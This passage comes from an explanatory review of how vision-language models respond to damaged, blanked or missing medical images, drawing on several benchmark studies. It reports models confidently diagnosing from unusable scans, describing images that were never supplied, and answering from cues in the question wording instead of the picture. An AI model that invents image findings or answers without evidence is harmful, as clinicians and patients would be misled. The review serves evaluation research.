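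Part of the difficulty seems to be knowing how experts separate the verdicts. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5 three worked examples, one for each verdict, its verdict score rose from 1.53 to 1.63, slightly above the experts' score. Completeness barely changed, from 1.20 to 1.22, so the examples apparently helped GPT-5 more with applying the labels than with finding flaws.

Models also did well when they had two images to compare. Kimi K2.5 scored 1.70 for picking the better one, and the experts scored 1.71. But a clinic often has only one image, and the better of two images may still be unusable.

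### Why specialised models did worse

Medical models did worse than most general ones on MedQ-Bench. On the perception questions, MedGemma-27B scored 57.2% and Lingshu-32B 50.9%, while BiMediX2-8B scored 35.1%, worse than random guessing. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, because Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model as large as Lingshu-32B, scored 59.3%.

Liu and colleagues blame the training, arguing that medical models learn to name anatomy and reach a diagnosis, and that the training data may contain too few ruined images. In one example, the experts rejected an abdominal CT scan covered in metal streaks. MedGemma-27B mentioned the streaks but called the scan "usable but not optimal". BiMediX2-8B found no significant artefacts and called the scan suitable for diagnosis.

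Their explanation is plausible, but little evidence supports it. Lingshu-32B, also a medical model, described the same scan as unreliable for diagnosis, while InternVL3-38B, a general model, called it usable. A better test would be to train one model with and without medical data and compare the two versions.

Three other models were trained to judge image quality, but this training didn't carry over well to medical scans. One, Q-Instruct, scored 78.3% on the yes-or-no questions, about the same as GPT-4o, but only 36.4% when asked which flaw was present. Its training seems to have helped it detect that something was wrong, but not identify the kinds of flaws found in medical images. Its written descriptions scored 3.39 out of 8, lower than every general model's.

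Other tests give mixed evidence on whether medical training makes models worse at basic checks. In *MedBLINK*, Bigverdi, Ikezogwo and colleagues (2025) asked models for basic observations, such as whether an X-ray was upside down. The four medical models averaged between 43.7% and 47.5%, only slightly above the 42.6% for random guessing, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 65.0%. But on MedObvious, the odd-image test by Khan and colleagues, the medical model Lingshu-7B had the second-highest average of the 17 models.

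### How the wording changes the answer

Telling a model where an image came from can change how it rates the image's quality. Ouaari and colleagues took clean images and added only one line to the prompt, such as a note that the image came from a world-class institution or from an old device. The note about a world-class institution raised ratings by an average of 17.2%, and the note about an old device lowered them by 14.7%. Ratings from both sizes of MedGemma fell by almost 38% with the old-device note.

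The question is about the picture the model has been given, though it isn't unreasonable to expect worse pictures from an old scanner. InternVL-8B's ratings are harder to defend. On one set of mammograms, they rose by an average of 95.6% across all the added notes, some flattering and some not. Adding a sentence may have affected the ratings more than what the sentence said.

Medical images often come with notes like these. Testers should therefore keep the wording identical for every image and remove names of hospitals and machines, unless they want to measure the effect of such details. Because Ouaari and colleagues added the notes only to clean images, their results do not show whether a famous hospital's name would make a model accept a ruined scan.

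Asking a model to look for a fault can also produce false alarms. In 705 of the 1,880 tasks in MedObvious, all the images in the grid belong together and the correct answer is that nothing is wrong. GPT-4o was right on 22.7% of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 26.3%, compared with 95.7% for a human expert. MedGemma 1.5-4B scored highest among the models, at 64.1%. If a clinic used these models to screen inputs, most of them would reject far more good inputs than the clinic could tolerate.

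The reply format also affected scores. MedGemma 1.5-4B scored 86.1% when asked to state the position of the odd image, but 23.6% when asked to pick the position from a list. Given this gap, a low score in one format is weak evidence that the model cannot detect the problem. Testers should try at least two formats before drawing that conclusion.

### What a good score leaves open

A model that does well on direct questions about image quality can detect and judge damage when told to. It may still diagnose from a damaged image when a doctor asks for a diagnosis, and models seldom mention poor quality unprompted.

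The way a VLM chooses its reply helps explain the difference. In the invented example from the first section, a model asked "Is there pneumonia?" scored "no" at 2, "yes" at 1 and "the image is unreadable" at −1. Suppose severe blur raises the score of any complaint about quality by 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged. "Unreadable" then scores 1 and its probability rises from 3.5% to 21%, but "no" is still the most likely reply, at 58%.

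Now suppose the tester asks whether the scan is good, usable or a reject. On a clear scan, "good" and "usable" each score 1 and "reject" scores 0, which gives "reject" a probability of about 16%. The same blur raises its score to 2 and its probability to 58%, so "reject" becomes the most likely reply. The blur had the same effect on the complaint's score in both cases, but the complaint became the most likely reply only when the question made it one of the expected answers.

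Direct questions also usually require one verdict per image. A model could give the expected verdict of "reject" for the streaked CT scan without being able to identify which clinical questions the scan can still be used to answer.

DrVD-Bench also shows that a model can do well on diagnosis while failing a simpler visual check. In one task, Zhou and colleagues showed models a CT scan beside a copy from which software had erased a lesion, and asked what kind of lesion was missing. OpenAI's o3 was right 19% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, both below the 26% for random guessing. On CT diagnosis, o3 scored 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%, compared with 24% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models learn to link the overall look of an image with a diagnosis without finding the lesion. A model that works this way could keep producing diagnoses after blur has hidden the evidence. However,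 the two tasks used different questions and images, so the results can't show whether a model diagnosed a patient whose lesion it had failed to find.

A poor score can be more informative than a good one if the tester has ruled out problems with wording and format. If a model can't tell ruined scans from readable ones when asked outright, any quality flags it gives during diagnosis are probably unreliable.

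To find out whether a model recognises damage but diagnoses anyway, a tester has to ask about both quality and diagnosis for the same image. None of the benchmarks in this section does this. The two questions belong in separate conversations, because asking about quality first would hint that something is wrong. Of the 60 unusable X-rays in the previous section's test set, for example, a model might reject 50 when asked about quality but flag only 10 when asked about an effusion. It would then have called at least 40 images unusable in one conversation without flagging them in the other.

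## Asking a clinical question and seeing whether the model objects

Doctors who show a scan to a VLM usually want to know about disease, and few will first ask whether the scan is readable. A realistic test therefore pairs an unusable image with an ordinary clinical question and records whether the model objects to the image without being asked about its quality.

Early models did badly. *CARES* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested four medical VLMs using a benchmark of about 41,000 questions. With heavy noise added to the images, the models no longer judged them accurately but seldom declined to answer. They also kept answering questions about unfamiliar types of scan.

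One of the four models, LLaVA-Med, did refuse 30% of requests to do something harmful, such as hiding or exaggerating a patient's condition, and it also refused some routine medical questions. These were policy refusals, which don't protect against a ruined scan.

### Ruined scans and a question about disease

Cheng and colleagues, whose four classes of reply are described in the first section, published a more detailed test in November 2025. They used 200 brain MRI scans, 200 OCT scans of the retina and 200 chest X-rays. Half of each set was normal. The other half showed brain tumours, disorders of the macula (the centre of the retina), or pneumonia, including COVID-19.

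Software then damaged every image in five ways: noise, motion, a bias field, cropping and rotation. Each kind of damage had a weak setting, meant to leave the image readable, and a strong one, meant to make it impossible to tell whether disease was present. The strong settings produced 5 × 200 = 1,000 supposedly unusable images for each image type.

The researchers asked the models about disease and counted how often GPT-4o, MedGemma and the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a problem with image quality. They left Llama 3.2 out of the count because it called most images diseased. On average, the four models flagged 19.4% of the strongly damaged brain scans, 12.8% of the OCT scans and 11.5% of the X-rays.

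Individual results varied far more than these averages suggest:

| Model | Images | Strong damage | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Brain MRI | Noise | 94.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Brain MRI | Motion | 82.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | Brain MRI | Motion | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | Brain MRI | Motion | 23.0% |
| MedGemma | OCT | Bias field | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | OCT | Bias field | 47.1% |

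The June version of Claude flagged nearly all the noisy brain scans but no strongly rotated ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models recognise the regular statistical pattern that added noise leaves in an image's brightness values. The October version, an upgrade, flagged fewer of the scans with motion than the June version did. The reason is hard to find from outside because Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained either version.

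All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates say little about the models that a hospital could use now.

### Were the images really unusable?

A low detection rate counts against a model only if the images were unusable, and the rotated ones were probably still usable. Cheng and colleagues note that rotation changes only an image's orientation. A radiologist can turn the picture back, and any tumour will still be there unless the rotation has pushed it out of the frame, so Claude was probably right not to flag these scans.

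If the averages weight the five kinds of damage equally and no model flagged any rotated image, leaving out rotation multiplies each average by 5/4, raising the detection rates to 24% for brain scans, 16% for OCT scans and 14% for X-rays. Cropping may not make an image unusable either, since the disease may lie in the part that remains. Leaving out both, again assuming no model flagged either, multiplies the original averages by 5/3 and gives 32%, 21% and 19%. Even at these upper limits, the models miss about two-thirds of the unusable brain scans and four-fifths of the others.

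A smaller concern is that some scans strongly damaged by noise, motion or bias fields may still have been readable. Cheng and colleagues set the strengths of these distortions in software beforehand, which they list as a limitation, and they describe no check by expert readers.

A second part of the study avoids this problem. It uses retinal photographs from hospitals in China, which ophthalmologists had either graded for diabetic eye disease or marked ungradable. The 100 ungradable photographs were poor when taken and could have several faults at once. MedGemma detected 78% of them, the highest rate of any model tested.

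MedGemma may have achieved this apparently good result by flagging poor-looking photographs in general. Cheng and colleagues tested it on 100 photographs that were poor but still gradable. Its specificity, the share of healthy eyes that it called healthy, was 77.5% lower on these than on good photographs. A flag on a readable image counted as a wrong answer, so MedGemma could have called many healthy eyes diseased, flagged many of them, or both. The published averages don't separate these errors, but readers could count the false flags in the hand-labelled replies that the researchers have released.

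The same scoring rule sets an upper limit on how often a model flagged clean images. GPT-4o diagnosed 77.8% of the undamaged OCT scans correctly, so it flagged at most 22.2% of them. It was right on 96% of the good photographs of healthy eyes, so it flagged at most 4% of those.

The rotated scans happen to be a useful control for the June version of Claude. It flagged none of them, so its 94.5% on noisy brain scans can't come from flagging everything. Mildly noisy scans would be a better control, because a model that flagged any visible grain would also leave the rotated scans unflagged.

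### When damage changes the diagnosis

A model that doesn't flag damage may mistake it for disease. When Cheng and colleagues added weak damage to chest X-rays, both versions of Claude labeled more of the images as diseased. The models identified more of the real cases, but their overall accuracy fell. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray and pneumonia appears as pale patches, so damage that lightens the lungs may look like infection.

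BiomedCLIP could only choose from preset categories, so it could not respond that an image was unusable. Its accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 76.0% to 46.6% when the researchers added weak noise. This was slightly worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, since half the X-rays showed disease.

Some damage raised accuracy. Weak cropping raised the October version of Claude's accuracy on brain scans by 13.3%, to 73.9%, perhaps because it removed empty background. A weak bias field raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.9%. Cheng and colleagues suspect this was because GPT-4o refused less often on the damaged scans. If so, a tester who compared total refusals before and after damage could conclude that GPT-4o became less cautious as the images got worse, when the change was in its policy refusals.

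### How a forced choice suppresses flags

The October version of Claude flagged 5.1% of severely damaged brain scans when it had to answer with only a category and 62.9% when it could answer freely. Cheng and colleagues also tried prompting the models to reason step by step.

The article gives the 62.9% figure, with the same confidence interval, for motion in one passage and for noise in another, so there is some doubt about which scans it refers to. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. The general finding doesn't depend on these two numbers, since Cheng and colleagues report that both freer prompts produced more flags than the bare category did.

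The invented scores from earlier sections show how an instruction can do this. After severe blur, "no" scored 2, "yes" scored 1 and "the image is unreadable" scored 1, which gave the complaint a probability of 21%. Suppose the instruction to reply with a single category lowers the score of every other reply by 3. The complaint then scores −2, and its probability falls to about 1.3%, even though the image is the same. The instruction makes the complaint less likely but still possible, which would explain why Claude still flagged a few scans. Those few flags would also be lost if a program accepted only two words as replies.

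A model can also easily make a forced choice without relying much on the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a test that replaces the correct image with another, such as a blank picture or a similar scan. The swap lowered accuracy on medical benchmarks by at most 6.5 percentage points, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that a model can score well by exploiting the name of the finding in the question.

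Ruining the scan has little effect on a model that barely uses it. The model can still answer "normal" or "diseased" from its language prior as easily as before, but it has to use the scan to describe what is in it.

### Describing before deciding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, tested whether a description leads a model to object when it otherwise fails to. They covered the main lesion in 200 skin photographs and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical VLM, to choose the most likely condition from a list. The list included only diseases, with no option to decline.

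With the lesion hidden, MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, and its default answer was basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. It also overused this diagnosis on uncovered photographs, and gave it for nearly all the pictures of lupus in one dataset. Its answers on the covered photographs therefore seem to reflect a general bias toward this diagnosis.

The researchers then changed the prompt so that MedGemma-4B had to describe the lesion's location, type, shape, colour and texture before choosing a condition. Its abstention rate rose from 12% (24 photographs) to 72% (144 photographs).

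The order of the words probably matters here, because each word a VLM writes affects the ones that follow. A VLM that answers directly has to give a diagnosis almost at once, but one that describes the image first may write that something covers the skin and no lesion is visible, which makes any diagnosis less likely to follow. In the invented example, if such a description raised the complaint's score from 1 to 3, the complaint's probability would rise from 21% to about 67%, making it the most likely reply.

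Wang and colleagues also looked for a change inside the model. As a VLM generates a word, it gives each earlier piece of the sequence a weight, called attention, which controls how much that piece contributes to the calculation. They measured the share of attention that went to the image:

image share = Σ *A*ᵢ (image pieces) / Σ *A*ⱼ (all pieces)

Here *A* is the weight on one piece. On one set of skin photographs, the image received 2.85% of the attention with direct answers and 3.98% with descriptions. On chest X-rays, the share rose from 3.02% to 4.24%. The relative increase was between 30% and 40% on all six datasets, which also included tissue samples, blood cells and CT scans.

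This measurement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers averaged the share over the whole reply, and words about colour or texture would naturally depend on the image more than the name of a disease does, so the final diagnosis may have depended on the image no more than before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further experiments to show a causal effect.

A more practical worry is that the new prompt might make MedGemma-4B abstain more on all photographs, covered or not. Wang and colleagues report no abstention rate for uncovered photographs, but their accuracy figures provide a partial check. With descriptions, MedGemma-4B correctly diagnosed 62.3% of the uncovered photographs in one dataset, so it abstained on at most 37.7% of them, well below 72%. However, that dataset was part of its training, and on another its accuracy was only 31.0%, so it could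 have abstained on up to 69.0% of those photographs. The prompt did raise accuracy on all five skin datasets, so it wasn't simply making the model abstain more.

The result may not carry over to blur and noise either. A covered lesion leaves an obvious gap in an otherwise sharp picture, and the prompt asked for the features that the cover had hidden. A noisy scan still shows something at every point, so a model could describe anatomy it can't make out.

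A model's conclusion can also fail to match its description of the image. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, warn that the reasoning a model writes out often sounds plausible without reflecting how it reached its answer. When Cheng and colleagues asked MedGemma to reason step by step about chest X-rays, its conclusion contradicted its reasoning on 20.4% of the clean images, and on 42.7% after they added weak motion. A model can likewise flag blur and still give a diagnosis, so it is safer to record the warning and the final answer separately.

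### Newer models and hidden evidence

*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. The researchers tested four medical VLMs on X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs. When they corrupted the input, including the images, the models gave confident but wrong answers.

In *MedVIGIL*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They built the test from 300 medical images, each with a question that requires the image. Radiologists wrote the answers and drew a box around the evidence in each image. Each question has five lettered options, one of which is a safe reply, such as that the image does not show enough. The model replies with a single letter.

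Two versions of each image matter most for judging quality flags. In one, software paints the box grey, so the model should decline to answer. In the other, software paints everything except the box grey. This second version is a control, because most of the image is missing but the model should still answer, since the part needed for the question is intact.

A separate set of questions uses intact images but contains a false premise, as if someone asked which rib was broken when none was. The model should reject the premise.

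| % correct | Intact image | Evidence hidden (decline) | All else hidden (answer) | False premise (reject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3 | 86.5 | 91.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 49.0 | 60.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 55.3 | 42.7 | 33.9 | 50.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7 | 41.7 | 64.6 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 31.7 | 39.1 | 12.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 37.0 | 40.6 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0 | 28.1 | 69.3 | 62.8 |
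| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0 | 13.5 | 63.0 | 77.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 55.3 | 12.0 | 40.1 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.5 declined on 49.0% of the images with hidden evidence, the most of any model, while the radiologist declined on 86.5%. The human figure is only a rough benchmark because it comes from one person, who had no part in building the test, but the gap is large. The models were given a suitable reply for declining, so the lack of one can't fully explain why models fail to object.

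GPT-5.4 nano declined to answer on 39.1% of the images with hidden evidence, nearly as often as Claude Opus 4.7. But it was right on only 12.0% of the control images, which still showed the evidence. Random guessing would be expected to get 20% right. GPT-5.4 nano may have declined fairly often whatever the image showed. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 64.6% of the controls, so its abstentions are better evidence that it detected what was missing.

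Jiang and colleagues' main safety measure is the silent failure rate, the share of false-premise questions on which a model fails to choose the safe reply. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, at 22.0%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 22.3%. The images behind these questions were intact, so a low rate doesn't show that a model can tell when an image no longer contains the answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, was good at rejecting false statements but declined on only 13.5% of the images with hidden evidence.

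Failures on false premises were more common on questions where a mistake would do more harm. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 30.9% of the questions about whether a finding was present and 28.4% of those about emergencies. GPT-4o failed on 68.9% of the emergency questions, and the radiologist on 12.2%.

Hiding one area of a scan is different from blurring all of it, and Jiang and colleagues leave whole-scan blurring out of their main test. In a side experiment, they blurred the images in steps and finally removed them. They kept the clean image's answer as the correct one throughout, so they were measuring how much the models used the picture, and a model that declined to answer got no credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.9% of the time with clear images and 9.1% with none.

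The second figure is far below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing, likely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 often picked the safe reply, which counted as an error. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, scored 20.6% without images, about the same as guessing. The answer letters each model chose would show how often it declined, but the accuracy figures don't. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 did mostly decline when the image was missing, it declined far more often than when only the relevant evidence was hidden, since it declined on just 24.0% of the images with the relevant area painted grey.

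The large drop also seems to conflict with the finding that swapping images hardly lowers scores on medical benchmarks. The radiologists removed questions whose wording gave away the answer, which may explain much of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly used the image on the remaining questions.

All of these results come from single-letter replies, with no room to describe the image first. Jiang and colleagues say they have yet to test modes in which models reason before answering, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 would decline far more often after describing the image, as MedGemma-4B did with skin photographs.

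## Offering a way to decline while the image degrades to black

Jiang and colleagues hid the visual evidence in a single step, so their test can't show how bad an image has to get before a model starts declining to answer. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) degraded images step by step until they were completely black, and offered the model an "I don't know" option at every step.

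### Fifteen steps to a black image

Hao and Floresca used three public collections. They took the yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. APTOS contains retinal photographs, which the model had to grade for diabetic eye disease. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions, which the model had to classify as one of seven conditions. Every question came with lettered options, the last of which was "I don't know", and they prompted the model to choose that option if it could not answer with confidence.

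The model did not write a free reply. Hao and Floresca supplied the opening words of the answer, read the score that the model gave each option letter at the next position, and turned the scores into probabilities with the softmax. The most probable letter counted as the answer. They measured how sure the model was by the *entropy* of the probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

Here *pₖ* is the probability of option *k*, and the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and about 1.10 when three options are equally likely. Hao and Floresca called an answer confident if its entropy was below 0.30 nats. If the third option has almost no probability, the most likely option needs about 91% for the answer to count as confident. The invented pneumonia probabilities in the first section (70.5%, 26% and 3.5%) have an entropy of about 0.71 nats, so the "no" in that example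 would not count as confident.

The researchers first showed the models clean images and kept only the cases a model answered correctly and confidently. This filter ruled out two of the three models. LLaVA-Med was confident on so few questions that only 24 cases remained. Ovis2.5-2B, a small general model, chose "I don't know" for every clean retinal photograph and for 98.6% of the radiology questions.

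That left MedGemma 1.5 4B, which was correct and confident on 58.9% of the radiology questions, 55.4% of the retinal photographs and 33.1% of the skin photographs. Hao and Floresca then took up to 64 cases for each correct answer, which gave them 128 radiology questions (half "yes" and half "no"), 256 retinal photographs and 346 skin photographs.

They damaged each image in two separate series, one with noise and one with blur. The severity *s* runs from 0 (the clean image) to 14 (an entirely black image). The same level of noise and blur may not be equally harmful.

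To find where MedGemma stopped being reliable, the researchers compared it with a program that always gives the same answer, which would score 50% on the radiology questions, 25% on the retinal photographs and 18.5% on the skin photographs. The breaking point, *s\**, is the first level at which MedGemma's share of confident correct answers is no higher than that program's score. On the radiology questions, all 128 answers were confident and correct at level 0, because the researchers had selected them on that basis. Only 52 (40.6%) were confident and correct at noise level 8, below the program's 50%, so *s\** is 8.

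### Who still answers at *s\**

Hao and Floresca then counted how often MedGemma still gave an answer at *s\** when it could have chosen "I don't know".

| Images | Damage | *s\** | Still answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | Blur | 7 | 16.0% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| Retinal photographs | Noise | 4 | 64.8% | 27.0% | 37.9% |
| Radiology questions | Noise | 8 | 84.4% | 67.2% | 17.2% |
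| Radiology questions | Blur | 7 | 86.7% | 67.2% | 19.5% |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 3 | 100% | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| Skin lesions | Blur | 5 | 100% | 35.0% | 65.0% |

MedGemma answered "I don't know" more often as retinal photographs became blurrier, much as a careful reader would. At blur level 4, it was right on 93.0% of them and abstained on 5.1%. By level 7, it abstained on 84.0%. It almost never abstained on skin lesions, answering "I don't know" in 35 of 9,688 replies across all the damaged photographs.

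Answering at *s\** is not always a mistake. On the radiology questions, MedGemma was still right 67.2% of the time, well above the 50% it would have scored by giving the same answer every time. It had passed *s\** because its confidence had dropped, but it may still have been getting some information from the image. Hao and Floresca warn that an answer at *s\** can rest on visual evidence. They describe no check by expert readers, so it is unclear how many of the images were unusable at that point. The skin results are more worrying, because nearly two-thirds of the answers were wrong and MedGemma could easily have declined to give them.

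The exact rates depend on the baseline for constant guessing and on when the photographs are resized. Before the researchers evened out the groups, 67.8% of the retinal cases that passed the filter had the same correct answer. If the baseline is set at that figure, *s\** for blur moves from level 7 to level 5, and the share of retinal photographs that MedGemma still answered rises from 16.0% to 71.9%. Shrinking the photographs to the model's input size before blurring them, rather than after, raises the 16.0% to 24.6%.

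In all these variations, MedGemma answered least often on retinal photographs and most often on skin lesions. That ranking seems more trustworthy than any single percentage, but it did not hold when the options were reordered.

### Moving the "I don't know" option

Hao and Floresca repeated the test on the same images with the options reversed, which put "I don't know" first, and again with the options rotated, which put it in the middle. For the retinal photographs, this changed the results completely:

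| Retinal photographs | "I don't know" last | First | In the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on a black image | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Still answered, noise at level 4 | 64.8% | 100% | about 86% |
| Still answered, blur at level 7 | 16.0% | 83.2% | 8.6% |

MedGemma chose "I don't know" for every black image when that option was last in the list, but graded all of them when it was anywhere else. With the option in the middle, the model abstained on 91.4% of the blurred photographs but none of the black ones, even though black images are the easiest to recognise as unusable.

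Part of the explanation seems to be a habit of choosing a particular letter. In the original order, MedGemma usually answered badly damaged retinal photographs with F, which stood for "I don't know". After the reversal, F stood for "no diabetic retinopathy", but MedGemma still gave it in 99.1% of replies to noisy photographs at level 4 and beyond. The reply that had looked cautious now ruled out the disease.

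The softmax shows how this can happen. Suppose a black image gives the model no reason to prefer any of six options, so each scores 0. If a slight preference for the last option then adds 2 to its score, that option gets a probability of about 60% and each of the others about 8%. A tester who had put "I don't know" last would conclude that the model recognises black images. MedGemma's preference can't be this simple, because in the rotated order it hardly ever gave the letter it had given before, and Hao and Floresca found no single rule that fits all three orders.

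The order of the options affected MedGemma's responses even on clean images. It was confident and correct on all of the clean skin photographs in the original order, but on only 39.6% of them after the reversal. On a sample of 120 clean radiology questions, it answered "no" to 65.8% in the original order and "yes" to 77.5% in the reversed order.

If a model declines to answer when the options are tested in only one order, that is weak evidence that it recognized the image as unusable. Tests with lettered answers should put the option to decline in several positions and report the result for each. Free-text replies avoid this problem but take more work to score.

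When Hao and Floresca left out the option to decline and allowed only the real grades, MedGemma graded every black retinal photograph as "moderate" disease. In another test, with a clean radiology image and every word of the question replaced by a row of Xs, it chose "I don't know" only 3.1% of the time.

### Reading the decision inside the model

The decision to abstain shows up inside MedGemma before it produces a letter. As a VLM processes a prompt, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers for every piece of text or image. Hao and Floresca recorded this list at the last piece of the prompt, with the image damaged to level *s\**, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether MedGemma would answer:

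*P*(answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of numbers, and *w* and *b* are weights that the classifier learns. The researchers tested the classifier on cases kept out of its training and measured AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen answered case above a randomly chosen abstention. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored between 0.895 and 0.994 on the retinal and radiology images. For the skin photographs, there were almost no abstentions for it to learn from.

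Readings from the last piece of the image were much less reliable, with scores from 0.396 to 0.905. This suggests that MedGemma decides largely while combining the image with the wording of the prompt. Readings taken with the clean image scored 0.713 to 0.825, so they partly predict which cases MedGemma will decline once the image is damaged.

This probe learned to predict what MedGemma would do, whether or not that was sensible, so a hospital could not rely on it to flag unusable images. If MedGemma were about to misread a ruined scan, a perfect probe would predict an answer and flag nothing. To catch such scans, a probe would need training on images that experts had labelled unusable. The retinal scores may also partly reflect the position of the "I don't know" option, since Hao and Floresca ran the probe only with the options in their original order. For blurred radiology images, the probe's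 data included only 18 abstentions.

### Right answers from a black image

At level 14 the picture contains no information about the patient, so a correct answer must come from something other than the image. Testers can use a *blank-image control*, in which they ask the same questions with a blank image and see which ones the model still gets right.

MedGemma answered 63.3% of the 128 radiology questions correctly with a black image. In the noise series, it answered 37 of them correctly at every level from clean to black. These 37 don't prove that MedGemma copes well with noise, because the correct answer to 34 of them was "no", which was also its most common reply to a black image in that option order. It said "no" 81 times and "yes" 32 times, and abstained 15 times.

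Always saying "no" would have scored only 50%, so the wording of the questions must have helped as well. Every question came with the same black picture, so only the wording could have led MedGemma to answer "yes" to some and "no" to others. The 63.3% probably overstates the effect for radiology questions in general, because Hao and Floresca had kept only questions that MedGemma answered confidently and correctly on clean images, and that selection favours questions whose wording points to the answer.

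The black image can also make a model appear to recover. On 42 radiology questions in the noise series, MedGemma stopped giving a confident correct answer and later gave one again. When Hao and Floresca left out the black image, only 2 of these recoveries remained. In the other 40, MedGemma's default answer to a black image probably happened to be correct.

### Answers with no image at all

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the image altogether. They wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without one to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, every model described or interpreted the missing image more than 60% of the time, without expressing doubt or mentioning that there was no image. Asadi and colleagues call this a *mirage*.

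Some replies were very detailed. GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report in the standard format. Gemini 3 Pro located a large stroke on the left side of the brain in an MRI scan that did not exist, and read the number plate "BYR 3342" from a missing photograph of a car. In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, with a note that one image was attached. Overall, it reported disease much more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

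The prompt made a large difference. When Asadi and colleagues added an ordinary instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Companies' own chat apps detected the missing picture more often than the same models did through a programming interface, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. A tester should therefore access the model the same way the clinic will.

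Asadi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks without their images and calculated a *mirage score*:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

Without the images, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 61.5% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy.

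The mirage score overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. A model that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the image and guesses at random without it would have a mirage score of 62.5%. MicroVQA has five options per question, so guessing gives about 20%. Subtracting 20 points from GPT-5.1's accuracy with and without the image lowers its mirage score from 71% to 57%, which is still high for a test of vision. The prompts also required an answer, so the score doesn't measure how often the models would have declined.

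Telling a model that the image is missing makes the control less sensitive. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when the prompt said there was no image and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues think the model then reasons more cautiously and relies less on hidden patterns in the questions. A tester who wants to know how well a model can do from the wording alone should leave the prompt unchanged.

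A model can top a benchmark using those patterns alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a collection about chest X-rays, with the pictures removed. On unseen test questions, it beat all the leading VLMs and scored more than 10% higher than the radiologists' average. It had learned how the benchmark's questions and answers are written, which would not help with a real patient. VLMs for driving can also answer from text alone, as the next section describes.

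One remedy is to delete every question that any of the tested models gets right without its image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks and three models, and only 23% to 26% of the questions remained. But the models got some of the deleted questions right only by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so nearly half would be deleted even if their wording contained no clues to the answers.

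The deletions also make the remaining questions unusually hard for a model that relies on the wording, because they are the ones on which such guesses fail. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

### How much the question gives away

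A right answer on a blank image may be luck, so one such answer says little about the question. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, instead measure how far the wording moves a model towards the right answer. Their *Prior Harnessing Index* (PHI) compares two prompts, neither of which has an image:

PHI = ln *p*(right answer | the question) − ln *p*(right answer | "What is the answer?")

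If the real question raises the probability of the right answer from 40% to 80%, PHI is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the question lowers it from 40% to 20%, PHI is −0.69. A tester needs the model's probabilities to calculate PHI, and many commercial models don't provide them.

Hao and Floresca found that MedGemma's PHI averaged 2.43 on the radiology questions it answered confidently and correctly with a clean image, and 1.00 on the others. Questions with a high PHI were also more likely to get an answer at *s\** instead of "I don't know". This link was modest, with an AUROC of 0.670 for noise and 0.653 for blur. It fits the idea that wording helps a model keep answering after the image has stopped being useful.

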